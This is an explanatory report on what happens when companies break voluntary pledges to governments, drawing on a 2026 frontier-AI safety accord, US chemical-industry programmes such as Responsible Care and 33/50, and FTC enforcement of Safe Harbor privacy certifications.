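# What happens when companies break voluntary promises to governments

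## What is a pledge to a government, and who can hold a company to it?

A pledge to a government is a non-binding promise that a company makes to a public authority, alone or with other companies, about how it will behave. Governments have accepted such promises from chemical manufacturers, from firms that handle personal data, from internet platforms and, more recently, from developers of artificial intelligence. A pledge often stands in for a law that the government could not pass or did not want. It carries no penalty of its own, so any pressure on the company to keep it has to come from another source.

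A recent example is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" ("frontier" refers to the most capable AI models), which President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and send the reports to a committee of its board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

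### Soft law and its neighbours

Lawyers call promises of this kind soft law, meaning rules or promises that aim to guide conduct but that no court can enforce as they stand. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) adopts the usual definition, which comes from the scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. Under this definition, hard law has three properties: it is legally binding (obligation), it specifies exactly what the parties must do (precision), and it gives a third party such as a court the authority to interpret and apply it (delegation). Soft law begins when any of these properties is weakened, so a binding treaty with very vague terms is somewhat soft.

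The September accord is soft on all three counts. It is voluntary. Its wording is loose, judging by the passages in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Companies must have "robust internal controls", and the clause on outside auditors sets no date for a first assessment and does not require its publication. As for delegation, Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement and that a committee of about ten would watch over it, which is weaker than giving that role to a court.

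Legal positivists, who hold that law is binding by definition, reject the idea of a sliding scale and regard "soft law" as a confusion. Shaffer and Pollack agree that, to a judge, an instrument either binds or doesn't, but they think the scale matters earlier, when the parties are still choosing what to sign. Both views are useful here because a company negotiating a pledge cares about its exact wording, while someone who later wants to sue over it mostly faces the question of whether it binds.

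Pledges to governments are a small part of AI soft law. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes soft law that includes technical standards, certification schemes and statements of principle, and cites a count of more than 600 AI programmes. The pledges to governments include the White House commitments of 2023, which 15 AI companies eventually joined, and the commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. Both are among the examples in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

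A pledge to a government differs from four similar kinds of commitment. If a company sells software to a ministry and promises in the contract to test it first, the ministry can sue when it doesn't. If the promise is a condition of a licence, the regulator can suspend the licence. An industry association's code is a promise among competitors, and the association's heaviest sanction is usually expulsion. A company's own policy is not a promise to another party. AI companies publish many of these policies, including safety frameworks, which describe how a company will test its most capable models for severe risks and act on the results, and the company can normally amend them whenever it likes. A pledge to a government resembles the contract and the licence condition in that a public authority has received the promise. The authority may object if the company breaks it but, as with an industry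 code or a company policy, has no legal right to make the company keep it.

It is not always clear whether a pledge counts as one made to a government. In December 2026, several AI developers signed the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted them. Because the king does not govern and a nonprofit wrote the text, the principles are a pledge to a government only in a loose sense. This matters for enforcement because it is unclear which minister, if any, would have to respond to a breach.

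### Why governments ask and companies agree

Nonbinding agreements are cheaper and quicker to negotiate than binding ones, and the parties can revise them as they learn. Shaffer and Pollack collect these arguments from writing about treaties, which adds that nonbinding agreements intrude less on national sovereignty. Companies have no sovereignty, but the arguments about saving time and revising terms apply to them reasonably well.

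Politicians also rely on private actors in technically complex fields because those actors know more, as Heritier and Eckert (2008) observe in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*. Trump made this point bluntly in September when he said it is "very hard" for anyone to come in and examine frontier models. Sometimes legislation also lacks the votes to pass. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap because Congress was at an impasse, the president opposed legislation, and the Speaker of the House said that technical progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete.

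Officials and executives negotiated the 2023 White House commitments quickly, but without public deliberation or authority from the legislature. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts this among the commitments' weaknesses, along with the AI companies' power to define the risks and choose the tests themselves.

Companies may sign a pledge to win goodwill, to attract customers who will pay for a cleaner or safer product, or to head off a tax or law they would like less. The economists Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, point to agreements in the German energy sector that followed threats of a carbon tax, and to Norwegian ones that followed threats of a tax on packaging. Even where a law is likely, a pledge lets the company choose its own method in the meantime, and it may shape the law. The September accord says that "it may make sense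 to codify these steps" over time, so the signatories have in effect written a first draft of a law. Researchers have run experiments to test whether voluntary action also weakens public support for a law.

### Four ways to fail

Pledges fail in different ways, and the differences decide who is in a position to notice.

- **Open breach.** The promise stands and the company acts against it. It said that it would test every model before release, and it released one untested. The contradiction is plain once someone has the facts, but the facts often sit inside the company.
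- **Missed deadline.** The company has not done the thing yet and says that it still will. Anyone with a calendar can catch this, provided that the pledge had a date in it. Many don't.
- **Quiet rewording.** The company changes the text until it fits the conduct. "Every model" becomes "every model that we consider high-risk", and only a reader who kept the old version can tell.
- **Withdrawal.** The company announces that the promise no longer applies to it. Nobody has to detect anything.

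Rewording deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because a company that has reworded its promise can truthfully report full compliance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds that AI companies revise their commitments unilaterally, and argues that the practice spreads because when one company weakens its safety standards, its competitors have a commercial reason to follow. Some revision is legitimate. A testing method from 2023 may be useless on a model from 2026, and a promise that could never be updated would soon require the wrong thing. Revision is a problem when a company changes the text without saying so, or only ever changes it to weaken the promise.

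### Keeping a promise and changing conduct

A company can fully keep its pledge even if the pledge had no effect on its behavior. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala, whom Shaffer and Pollack quote, separates compliance from effectiveness. Compliance means only that conduct matches the rule, while effectiveness means that the rule caused the company to act differently.

Judging a pledge's effectiveness requires a baseline, meaning what the company would have done without the pledge. If a company already tests all its models and then promises to do so, it will have a perfect record, but the pledge will have changed nothing. Suppose another company promises to halve its emissions and cuts them by only 40%, but would have cut nothing otherwise. Its pledge did more good than the first company's, even though it was broken.

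A company's baseline, meaning what it would have done without signing, is hard to observe, but there are some signs that a pledge may add little. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the September accord in some form, or had already promised them elsewhere. A high score on those steps a year later would be very weak evidence that the accord had changed what the companies did.

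### What a breach costs

The logic of enforcement fits in one line. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, and no study has estimated it, although it has relatives in economics: Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled agreements that polluters join because a threat of legislation hangs in the background. A company keeps its pledge when

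c < p × (L + q × S)

Here c is the cost of keeping the pledge, and p is the chance that someone notices a breach. L is the company's direct loss if someone does, from lost customers, departing staff or a fine. q is how much the breach raises the chance of a new law, and S is what that law would cost the company.

Suppose c = 20, L = 10 and S = 200, in millions of dollars, with p = 0.3 and q = 0.2. A breach that comes to light costs the company 10 + 0.2 × 200 = 50 on average. The chance of it coming to light is 0.3, so the expected cost of a breach is 0.3 × 50 = 15. That is less than 20, so the company does better to break its pledge. If p rises to 0.5 with the other values unchanged, the expected cost becomes 25, and the company does better to keep it.

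A lever is anything that raises the cost to a company of breaking a pledge, and each one works on a particular term:

| Lever | What it does | Term it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Public tracking | Scores companies against the text of their pledges | p |
| Outside audit | Looks at conduct that outsiders cannot see | p |
| Naming and shaming | Gives customers, staff, investors or politicians a reason to react | L |
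| Lawsuits | Add damages or a fine, for instance under deception law, which penalises misleading statements | L |
| Conversion into statute | As a threat, makes a law likelier after a breach; once passed, puts a legal penalty in place of the pledge | q, then the whole right-hand side |

With p at 0.3, the company would keep its promise if L rose from 10 to about 27, or if q rose from 0.2 to a little over 0.28. Neither change is enormous, but 40 of the 50 that a discovered breach costs comes from the prospect of a law. If q were zero, even certain discovery would cost the company only 10, half of what it saves by breaking the promise, so no amount of tracking would be enough by itself. That result depends on a small L. A company that stood to lose 70 in customers and staff would keep its word at p = 0.3 even with no prospect of a law.

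The model may also explain why a company might prefer rewording a pledge to withdrawing it. An announced withdrawal has p = 1 and costs the full 50 (perhaps less, if people give some credit for candour), whereas a quiet edit may go unnoticed for years. The cost c includes only spending above the baseline of what the company would have spent anyway. A pledge to carry on as before therefore has a c of roughly zero, and the company has reason to keep it even if detection is unlikely or the penalty is small. Companies may therefore be most reliable at keeping the promises that require the least extra effort.

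### Why companies free-ride

The discussion so far has assumed a single company, but most pledges have several signatories. The prospect of a law is then a much weaker deterrent to breaking the pledge, because the law would apply to all of them, no matter which one prompted it.

Suppose ten similar companies have signed, and legislators judge the industry as a whole, so one company's breach adds only 0.02 to the chance of a law. The expected cost to all ten is still 10 × 0.02 × 200 = 40, but the company that broke the pledge bears only 4 of it. Even at p = 0.5, its expected loss is now 0.5 × (10 + 4) = 7, against a saving of 20. Reputation works in much the same way when the public can't tell the companies apart. Each signatory benefits from the industry's good name whether or not it contributes, and competitors share the disgrace of a breach. Taking the shared benefit while leaving the cost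 to others is called free-riding.

Dawson and Segerson consider two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. A regulator wants to reduce the total from 20 to 16, and will tax both firms $4 a unit if they don't make the cut voluntarily. If one firm refuses to help, the other must make the whole cut to avoid the tax. The firms' profits are as follows.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
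| Both cut to 8 units | $96 | $96 |
| Only A cuts, to 6 units | $84 | $100 |
| Only B cuts, to 6 units | $100 | $84 |
| Neither cuts, and both pay the tax | $64 | $64 |

Fair sharing is unstable because either firm can raise its earnings from $96 to $100 by dropping out. If one does, the other still prefers earning $84 by making the whole cut to earning $64 by dropping out too. The industry then meets its target even though one firm free-rides. This is wasteful, because the two firms earn $184 in total, compared with $192 before tax if they had split the cut. A tougher target of 12 units makes the arrangement less stable. A firm acting alone would earn $36, the same as under the tax that this target requires, so both firms refusing also becomes a stable outcome.

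The encouraging half of this result depends on a total, such as tonnes of pollution, that one firm can meet on another's behalf. Safety testing mostly doesn't work this way, since careful testing by five AI companies doesn't make a sixth company's untested model any safer.

There is also evidence that the threat of legislation alone is not always enough to make an industry regulate itself. Political scientists call this threat the "shadow of hierarchy", and the hypothesis is that industries regulate themselves when they believe the state will otherwise step in. Meyer, who tests this hypothesis against the work of Heritier and Eckert, examined intermodal transport, which moves freight by a combination of road, rail and ship. The European Commission's threat to legislate there was, by his account, very credible, and public bodies had a fair degree of control over the process, but self-regulation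 still failed. Free-riding is one possible reason, since each company can believe a threat against the whole industry and still wait for the others to act.

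## How did the chemical industry's voluntary programmes perform?

Free-riding is hard to measure in most industries because outsiders can't see what each company does. American chemical makers are an exception, because since 1987 their factories have had to report releases of toxic chemicals every year to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Researchers can therefore compare companies that made a promise with companies that didn't, both before and after the promise existed. The factories estimate the figures themselves, but the law requires both groups to report.

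Under Responsible Care, chemical companies answered to their own trade association, which presented the programme to the public as evidence that the industry could govern itself. Companies made the industry's other three promises directly to EPA.

| Programme | Who received the promise | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (mid-1980s in Canada, late 1980s in the US) | The trade association | To follow codes of good management practice |
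| 33/50 (1991) | EPA | To cut releases of 17 chemicals, by amounts that each company chose |
| High Production Volume Challenge (1998) | EPA | To supply basic safety data on heavily used chemicals |
| PFOA Stewardship Program (2006) | EPA | To phase out one persistent chemical and its relatives |

### Responsible Care

In the early 1980s Dow Canada surveyed people at different distances from its plants. Those within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, while those further away judged Dow by the whole industry (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, *Responsible Care*, 2004). Good conduct therefore did little for a company's reputation unless its competitors behaved well too.

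The Canadian producers' association wrote a one-page statement of principles in 1979. Several members balked at signing it, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might use it as the standard of proper care after an accident. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the association made the statement a condition of membership. It hoped voluntary action would forestall the kind of regulation then spreading in the United States. By some accounts the American association followed in 1988, though its members did not ratify the programme until October 1989.

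The American version had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* notes that the codes required companies to carry out certain activities but set no limits on what their factories released. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount, so a company could satisfy it by phasing out a solvent or by using less office paper.

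The association enforced the programme gently. Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had not expelled any company when King and Lenox published their study in 2000. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because competition law limits how far rivals can punish one another. The Canadian association went a little further. It asked one company to leave for neglecting its duty to consult the public, and it introduced outside verification in 1994.

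### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used inventory data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical plants. They weighted each chemical inversely by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report under federal law, because chemicals differ enormously in toxicity. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. Plants also differ in size, so King and Lenox predicted each plant's emissions from its workforce and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant on how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

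Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable non-members at the start, and they improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Its pace picked up after the programme began because non-members started improving faster, while members improved no faster than before.

This doesn't yet show that the promise failed, because companies chose whether to join. Perhaps those with old plants and bad reputations joined to deflect criticism, and would have lagged anyway, a problem economists call self-selection. King and Lenox first controlled for size, visibility and starting emissions. They then ran a fixed-effects model, which compares each company with itself over time and so removes the effect of any permanent differences between companies. The gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. However,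 this estimate relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and there weren't many of them. King and Lenox concluded that they could not firmly say the programme had slowed its members' progress, but were more confident that it had not sped it up.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve the problem with instrumental variables. An instrument is something that makes a company more likely to join but has no separate effect on the pollution in question. Some of their instruments came from the circumstances of a company's other plants. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, since it has to do some of the work anyway, and once Dow joins, its plant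 in Louisiana belongs too. New Jersey politics should have no other effect on pollution in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant then does worse than similar plants whose owners stayed out, membership is the likely reason. Some companies have only one plant, so for the full sample Gamper-Rabindran and Finger relied on other instruments, such as whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

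A study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 found that programme members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants owned by non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so membership delayed progress by nearly four years.

I'd put more weight on the absence of a benefit than on the 15.9%.

The comparison is misleading if pressure in New Jersey affects Louisiana other than through membership. Membership would look worse than it was if Dow moved dirty production from New Jersey to Louisiana, and better if Dow's engineers applied in Louisiana something they had learned in New Jersey. The earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, found no reduction on average, and only a few versions of the model showed an increase (of 7–9% in air pollution relative to workforce). It also checked whether some members cut pollution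 while others free-rode, as Dawson and Segerson's theory allows. A small subset of plants cut pollution because of the programme, but a much larger subset increased it.

King and Lenox suggest that a promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution because membership worked like insurance, making companies look alike so that a poor performer attracted less attention. Later evidence fits this explanation. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned workplace safety inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did less damage to other chemical companies after the industry had set up its programme, a protection that members had whatever their emissions.

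Membership does seem to have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that it prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, though both methods show an improvement. A plausible explanation is that an explosion hurts the company that causes it, and fear of another Bhopal had brought the companies together. An explosion damages the plant and makes the news, while slightly higher emissions rarely have such consequences.

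### What certification changed

When newspapers covered the poor results in 2002, industry representatives replied that they had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

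The main reform was compulsory certification by independent auditors, which the association announced in 2002 and launched in 2005. Every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Auditors visited both headquarters and factories. This looked like the remedy King and Lenox had proposed, scrutiny by informed outsiders.

Third-party certification made no measurable difference to emissions or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation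 of accidents*, made a similar comparison across 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents. Either study could have missed a small benefit.

The most likely reason is that auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and checking progress towards them. They did not hold it to a particular level of emissions. The growth of regulation may matter as much. Laws and regulations covered 13% of the activities in Responsible Care in 1988 and 75% by 2002, according to a draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). By the time auditing began, the law already required most of what companies had promised.

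Self-regulation seems to have worked better in the American nuclear industry. Its operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants for danger and, by the account that King and Lenox cite, greatly reduced the risk of accidents. A bad report could close a reactor: the institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The regulator may not deserve all the credit, because there were also fewer companies than in the chemical industry, and they competed less.

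### 33/50 and the cuts that came before it

The EPA launched the 33/50 programme in February 1991 to see whether voluntary action could reduce pollution faster than regulation alone. It wanted national releases of 17 toxic chemicals to fall from their 1988 level by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. It wrote to the chief executives of thousands of companies, beginning with the heaviest polluters. Each company could choose its own goal and method and, if it liked, a later baseline year. Companies that cut emissions got public recognition, and early cuts could also earn them extra time to comply with new Clean Air Act standards.

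The 1,294 companies that joined were only 13% of those eligible, but they accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 releases. The programme's final record (EPA, 1999) reports that releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule.

It is unclear how much of this fall the programme caused. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated in *Toxic Substances* (1994) that about 40% of the reductions up to 1992 happened before the programme began. It also found that 26% came from companies that hadn't joined, though the two groups overlap. Without the non-participants' cuts, the country would have missed the 1992 target. The first 200 or so companies had made their commitments by July 1991 (EPA 1991), so their promises can hardly explain a fall between 1988 and 1990.

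EPA replied, correctly, that participants cut their releases faster than non-participants once the programme was running, but the participants had also been cutting faster before it began. EPA's final totals, in millions of pounds, allow a rough check.

| | 1988 | 1990 | 1995 | Average yearly fall, 1988–90 | Average yearly fall, 1990–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 935 | 743 | 338 | 10.8% | 14.6% |
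| Non-participants | 562 | 522 | 335 | 3.6% | 8.5% |

Participants sped up by 3.8 percentage points a year and non-participants by 4.9, so on this crude test, joining the programme added nothing. The test ignores differences between the companies, and two years is a short time to judge a trend. EPA's letters may also have prompted some companies to act without joining, in which case the programme did some good that isn't counted in this comparison.

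33/50 looks more effective when the chemicals it targeted are compared with others. Releases of the 17 targeted chemicals fell by 47% between 1990 and 1995, against 25% for other chemicals in the inventory. More than a quarter of the fall in targeted chemicals came from 1,1,1-trichloroethane, an ozone-depleting industrial solvent whose production the United States was banning under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Without the ozone-depleting chemicals, the decline was still 40%. But EPA had deliberately picked chemicals that the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 were going to regulate, so companies had a reason to reduce them even without a promise.

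Economists have disagreed about how much the 33/50 programme achieved. Khanna and Damon (1999) credited it with significant reductions. Vidovic and Khanna's *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (2007) attributed the decline after 1991 to a trend independent of the programme. Innes and Sam (2008) explain that the dispute is over time effects, meaning changes that affected all companies in a given year. A 2007 review in *Resources* of several voluntary schemes, including 33/50, found no truly convincing evidence of dramatic environmental gains. Overall, the evidence suggests that the programme had a modest effect at best.

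EPA could check the pledges of 779 companies against the 1988 baseline. Of these, 593 met their pledges, and as a group they beat their targets by more than half, which suggests that many had chosen easy ones. The other 186 promised to cut 54 million pounds but cut only 14 million. All of that reduction came before 1991, and their releases rose slightly while the programme was running. EPA had no penalty for companies that missed their targets. It also didn't require companies to explain how they had made their cuts, because it worried that more paperwork would discourage them from joining. Since the programme's totals left out material sent away for recycling, a company could also lower its total by sending waste for recycling instead of producing less.

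### The High Production Volume Challenge

In 1998 EPA asked the industry for safety data. A review had found that, of some 2,800 chemicals made in or imported into the United States in large quantities, fewer than 7% had a full set of basic safety data available to the public, and almost half had none. Vice President Al Gore called on the industry to fill the gap. Environmental Defense, a campaign group whose own study, *Toxic Ignorance*, had drawn attention to the problem, designed the programme with EPA and the manufacturers' association. Companies volunteered to "sponsor" a chemical, which meant collecting the existing data on it and filling in what was missing.

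EPA needed companies to volunteer because its legal powers were awkward to use. GAO pointed out in 2005 that under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, companies didn't have to test even new chemicals before submitting them for review unless EPA had issued a test rule. Writing such rules for thousands of chemicals would have taken a very long time.

The scheme gave companies a reason to free-ride, because if one maker of a chemical sponsored it, the others also benefited from the data. But since companies sponsored specific chemicals, it was easy to see which ones had no sponsor. These became known as "orphans", and EPA then issued test rules that compelled the manufacturers of some of them to produce the data.

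The threat of a test rule was more direct than the threat behind Responsible Care, which was a law for the whole industry. A test rule for an orphan chemical fell only on the few companies that made it. They couldn't count on competitors in other markets to save them from the rule, and they knew roughly what it would demand. But the threat was limited because EPA had to prepare each rule separately, so a company could reasonably gamble that its chemical would be far down the list. Even a company that sponsored a chemical could deliver its data late or supply poor data.

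### Why the PFOA promise held

Manufacturers used PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid) to make non-stick coatings and many other products. The chemical persists in the environment and can build up in people. In 2006 EPA and eight manufacturers, including DuPont, agreed on the PFOA Stewardship Program. The companies were to eliminate nearly all their emissions of PFOA and related chemicals, and nearly all traces of them in their products, by 2010. They were also to work towards eliminating the rest by 2015. They reported to EPA each year, and all eight eventually said they had met the goals.

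This programme was formally as voluntary as 33/50, but its commitments were much stricter. Every company accepted the same targets and dates, so none could choose an easy goal. With only eight signatories, any company that fell behind would be easy to identify, and EPA would learn of problems from annual reports well before the final deadline.

The circumstances were also unusually favourable. People living near DuPont's West Virginia plant, whose drinking water contained PFOA, had already brought a class action against the company, and EPA had brought a case over its failure to report what it knew about the chemical. Any manufacturer could see that continuing to release PFOA might be ruinously expensive. Replacing it was also getting easier, as the industry had developed more than 150 alternatives to PFOA and its chemical relatives by early 2012, according to ISHN's *EPA says industry is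 voluntarily reducing toxic chemicals* (2012). In terms of the model in the previous section, the cost of keeping the promise was falling while the direct loss from breaking it was already high.

It is hard to say how much the pledge achieved, because there is no similar group of manufacturers outside the programme to compare the eight companies with. With lawsuits pending and substitutes arriving, some of them would surely have abandoned PFOA anyway. The pledge may have made the phase-out happen sooner and kept the slower companies on schedule. It may also have encouraged the search for substitutes, in which case the substitutes are partly a result of the pledge.

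The pledge didn't bind companies that hadn't signed it, including foreign producers whose goods might still contain the chemicals. EPA later addressed part of this problem with a rule that requires companies to notify it before they start or resume certain uses, so that it can review and restrict them. By then the eight signatories had little reason to object, since they had already paid to switch and the rule made it harder for competitors to undercut them with the old chemicals.

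## What happened to companies that broke privacy promises certified to a government?

American companies that wanted to receive personal data from Europe made promises as voluntary as the chemical makers' pledges to EPA. But they had to publish these promises, and American law forbids companies to mislead the public, so the government could pursue a company that broke one.

### How Safe Harbor worked

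Since 1995 the European Union has generally banned the export of personal data, so that companies can't escape its privacy rules by moving the data abroad. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* describes the ban. It was published by noyb, the campaign group of Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer who has fought EU-US data transfer arrangements in court. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can exempt a country by issuing an "adequacy decision", a finding that the country protects personal data well enough.

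The United States had no comprehensive privacy law and preferred to let companies regulate themselves. In 2000 the two sides settled on a compromise called Safe Harbor. The Commission would accept individual American companies if they promised to follow seven privacy principles, which included telling people what data a company collects and letting them opt out, according to Quartz's *Hundreds of American companies are lying about data privacy*. It worked like this:

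1. The company declared to the US Department of Commerce that it followed the principles, and repeated the declaration every year. This is self-certification: the company vouched for itself.
2. It published a privacy policy containing the same promise.
3. It named an independent body to settle complaints, or agreed to cooperate with a panel of European data protection authorities.
4. The Department put the company on a public list, and European businesses could then send it personal data.
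5. If the company's conduct didn't match its published promise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could take action against it.

The FTC's power came from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The agency set out its test for deception in 1983 and has since restated it (FTC 2016). A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what consumers do or decide about a product. The 1983 statement gives examples of practices that had been found deceptive, including "failure to perform promised services", which is close to what a company does when it breaks a pledge.

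A company could stay out of Safe Harbor, or leave it, without giving the FTC grounds for complaint. But if it told the public that it belonged when it didn't, the FTC could act against it for making a false claim. Intent is not part of the test, so this also applied to a company that forgot to renew its certificate and left the old wording on its website.

The FTC's authority depended on the public statement, so a company that certified itself to the Department but published no privacy policy might have been out of the agency's reach. European officials pointed this out in a 2004 review. *The US Safe Harbor* (Connolly, 2008), which looked up every company on the list, found that the problem was still common four years later.

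### The 2008 audit

Chris Connolly, a director of the Australian consultancy Galexia, downloaded the Department's list on 17 October 2008, and over four weeks Galexia checked each entry against the company's website. The check covered only one of the seven principles, the one on enforcement and complaints, because an outsider can test much of it by reading. Each step removed the companies that failed it.

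| Reason for removing companies | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| (All entries on the list) | | 1,597 |
| Duplicate or test entry, or no European data | 26 | 1,571 |
| Certificate not current | 462 | 1,109 |
| Privacy policy missing or unreachable | 57 | 1,052 |
| Policy doesn't mention Safe Harbor | 127 | 925 |
| Policy gives no information on the complaints body | 279 | 646 |
| Complaints body too expensive for consumers | 107 | 539 |
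| Complaints body or privacy programme closed, or company not a member | 34 | 505 |
| Policy available only by password or on request | 151 | 354 |
| Unauthorised seal or false claim of official certification | 6 | 348 |

Of the 1,109 current members, 348 (31%) met the basic requirements for handling complaints. At the time, the Department was telling the public that more than 1,500 companies took part.

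Some of these tests were strict. Galexia couldn't read the 151 policies that required a password or an email request, and some of them may have been good. The expensive complaints bodies were real, although at the American Arbitration Association a consumer would have paid for at least four hours of an arbitrator's time, at $120 to $1,200 an hour, plus a fee of more than $900. But even if all 151 policies were sound and cost didn't matter, only about 600 companies would have passed, a little over half. The audit also didn't check the principles about what companies did with people's data, so probably fewer than 348 kept the whole promise.

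Connolly also found 206 organisations that claimed on their websites to be Safe Harbor members when they weren't. More than half of these claims were over a year out of date, and the oldest dated from June 2003. TRUSTe, a private privacy certifier, had vouched for the membership of 26 organisations not on the current list. Connolly found no sign that the authorities had acted against any of the false claims.

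### Cases about membership and cases about conduct

The following year, in October 2009, the FTC (2009) announced settlements with six companies that had let their certificates lapse while still claiming to hold them. The audit may have prompted this, but Foley & Lardner's *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to Be Safe Harbor Certified*, which mentions Galexia's report, calls the reason for the investigations unclear. Even if all six companies were among Connolly's 206, the settlements did not cover the other 200.

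The charges were also narrow. Hogan Lovells' *FTC settles Safe Harbor enforcement actions with six companies* points out that the FTC did not address whether the companies had followed the privacy principles. A company could have been charged for forgetting to renew its certification even if it had protected all its European customers' data, while one that abused the data but renewed on time would not have faced this kind of charge.

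In 2011, the FTC charged Google with violating the substance of Safe Harbor, the first time it had brought such a charge against any company. Google had launched the Buzz social network the year before, using information from its email service, Gmail. The FTC alleged that this broke Google's own privacy promises. According to Kelley Drye's *Google Buzz Settlement Includes Two Privacy Settlement "Firsts" for the FTC* (2011), the FTC also alleged that Google hadn't properly told Gmail users it would use their information for a new purpose, as Safe Harbor's notice principle required, or given them an adequate way to refuse, as its choice principle required. The FTC also objected that Google hadn't adequately disclosed that Buzz would make public some of the people whom a user emailed most.

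Galexia (2013) lists Facebook and MySpace alongside Google in its account of enforcement, and reports some improvement since 2008 in both compliance and policing. The improvement in false claims was small. Quartz reported Connolly's 2013 estimate that one in seven claims of Safe Harbor membership was false. In 2008 there were 206 false claims and 1,109 current members, so roughly one claim in six was false if every member claimed membership publicly. Some members never mentioned Safe Harbor on their websites, so the false share of public claims may have been somewhat higher.

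The European Commission then urged the FTC to step up enforcement. Less than two months later, in January 2014, the FTC settled with 12 more companies, including three National Football League teams (Denvil, 2014, *FTC Settles Actions Against Twelve Companies for Improperly Representing Safe Harbor Certification*). The timing suggests that the request mattered, though the FTC had probably begun earlier, since 12 settlements take a while to negotiate. In 2015 it settled with two companies whose certificates had lapsed, one of which had also falsely claimed to hold a TRUSTe licence (JD Supra, 2015). It also brought a batch of 13 cases. Seven of those companies had let their certificates lapse, and the FTC alleged that the other six, including Just Bagels and Dale Jarrett Racing Adventure, had never applied.

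The FTC brought 39 enforcement actions in all under Safe Harbor, according to the Benton Institute's *Three Companies Agree to Settle FTC Charges They Falsely Claimed Participation*. Of these, 33 came in batches in 2009, 2014 and 2015, and all 33 were essentially about membership in the program.

The same pattern continued under Privacy Shield, which replaced Safe Harbor in 2016. The FTC's first three cases, in 2017, concerned companies that had claimed membership without finishing the paperwork. Four of the five companies in a 2019 batch had done the same. The fifth had let its certificate lapse and ignored warnings from the Department of Commerce. PubKGroup reports that the FTC also accused this company of misconduct beyond its membership status, namely skipping the yearly check of its own compliance and neglecting its duties towards data it had already collected.

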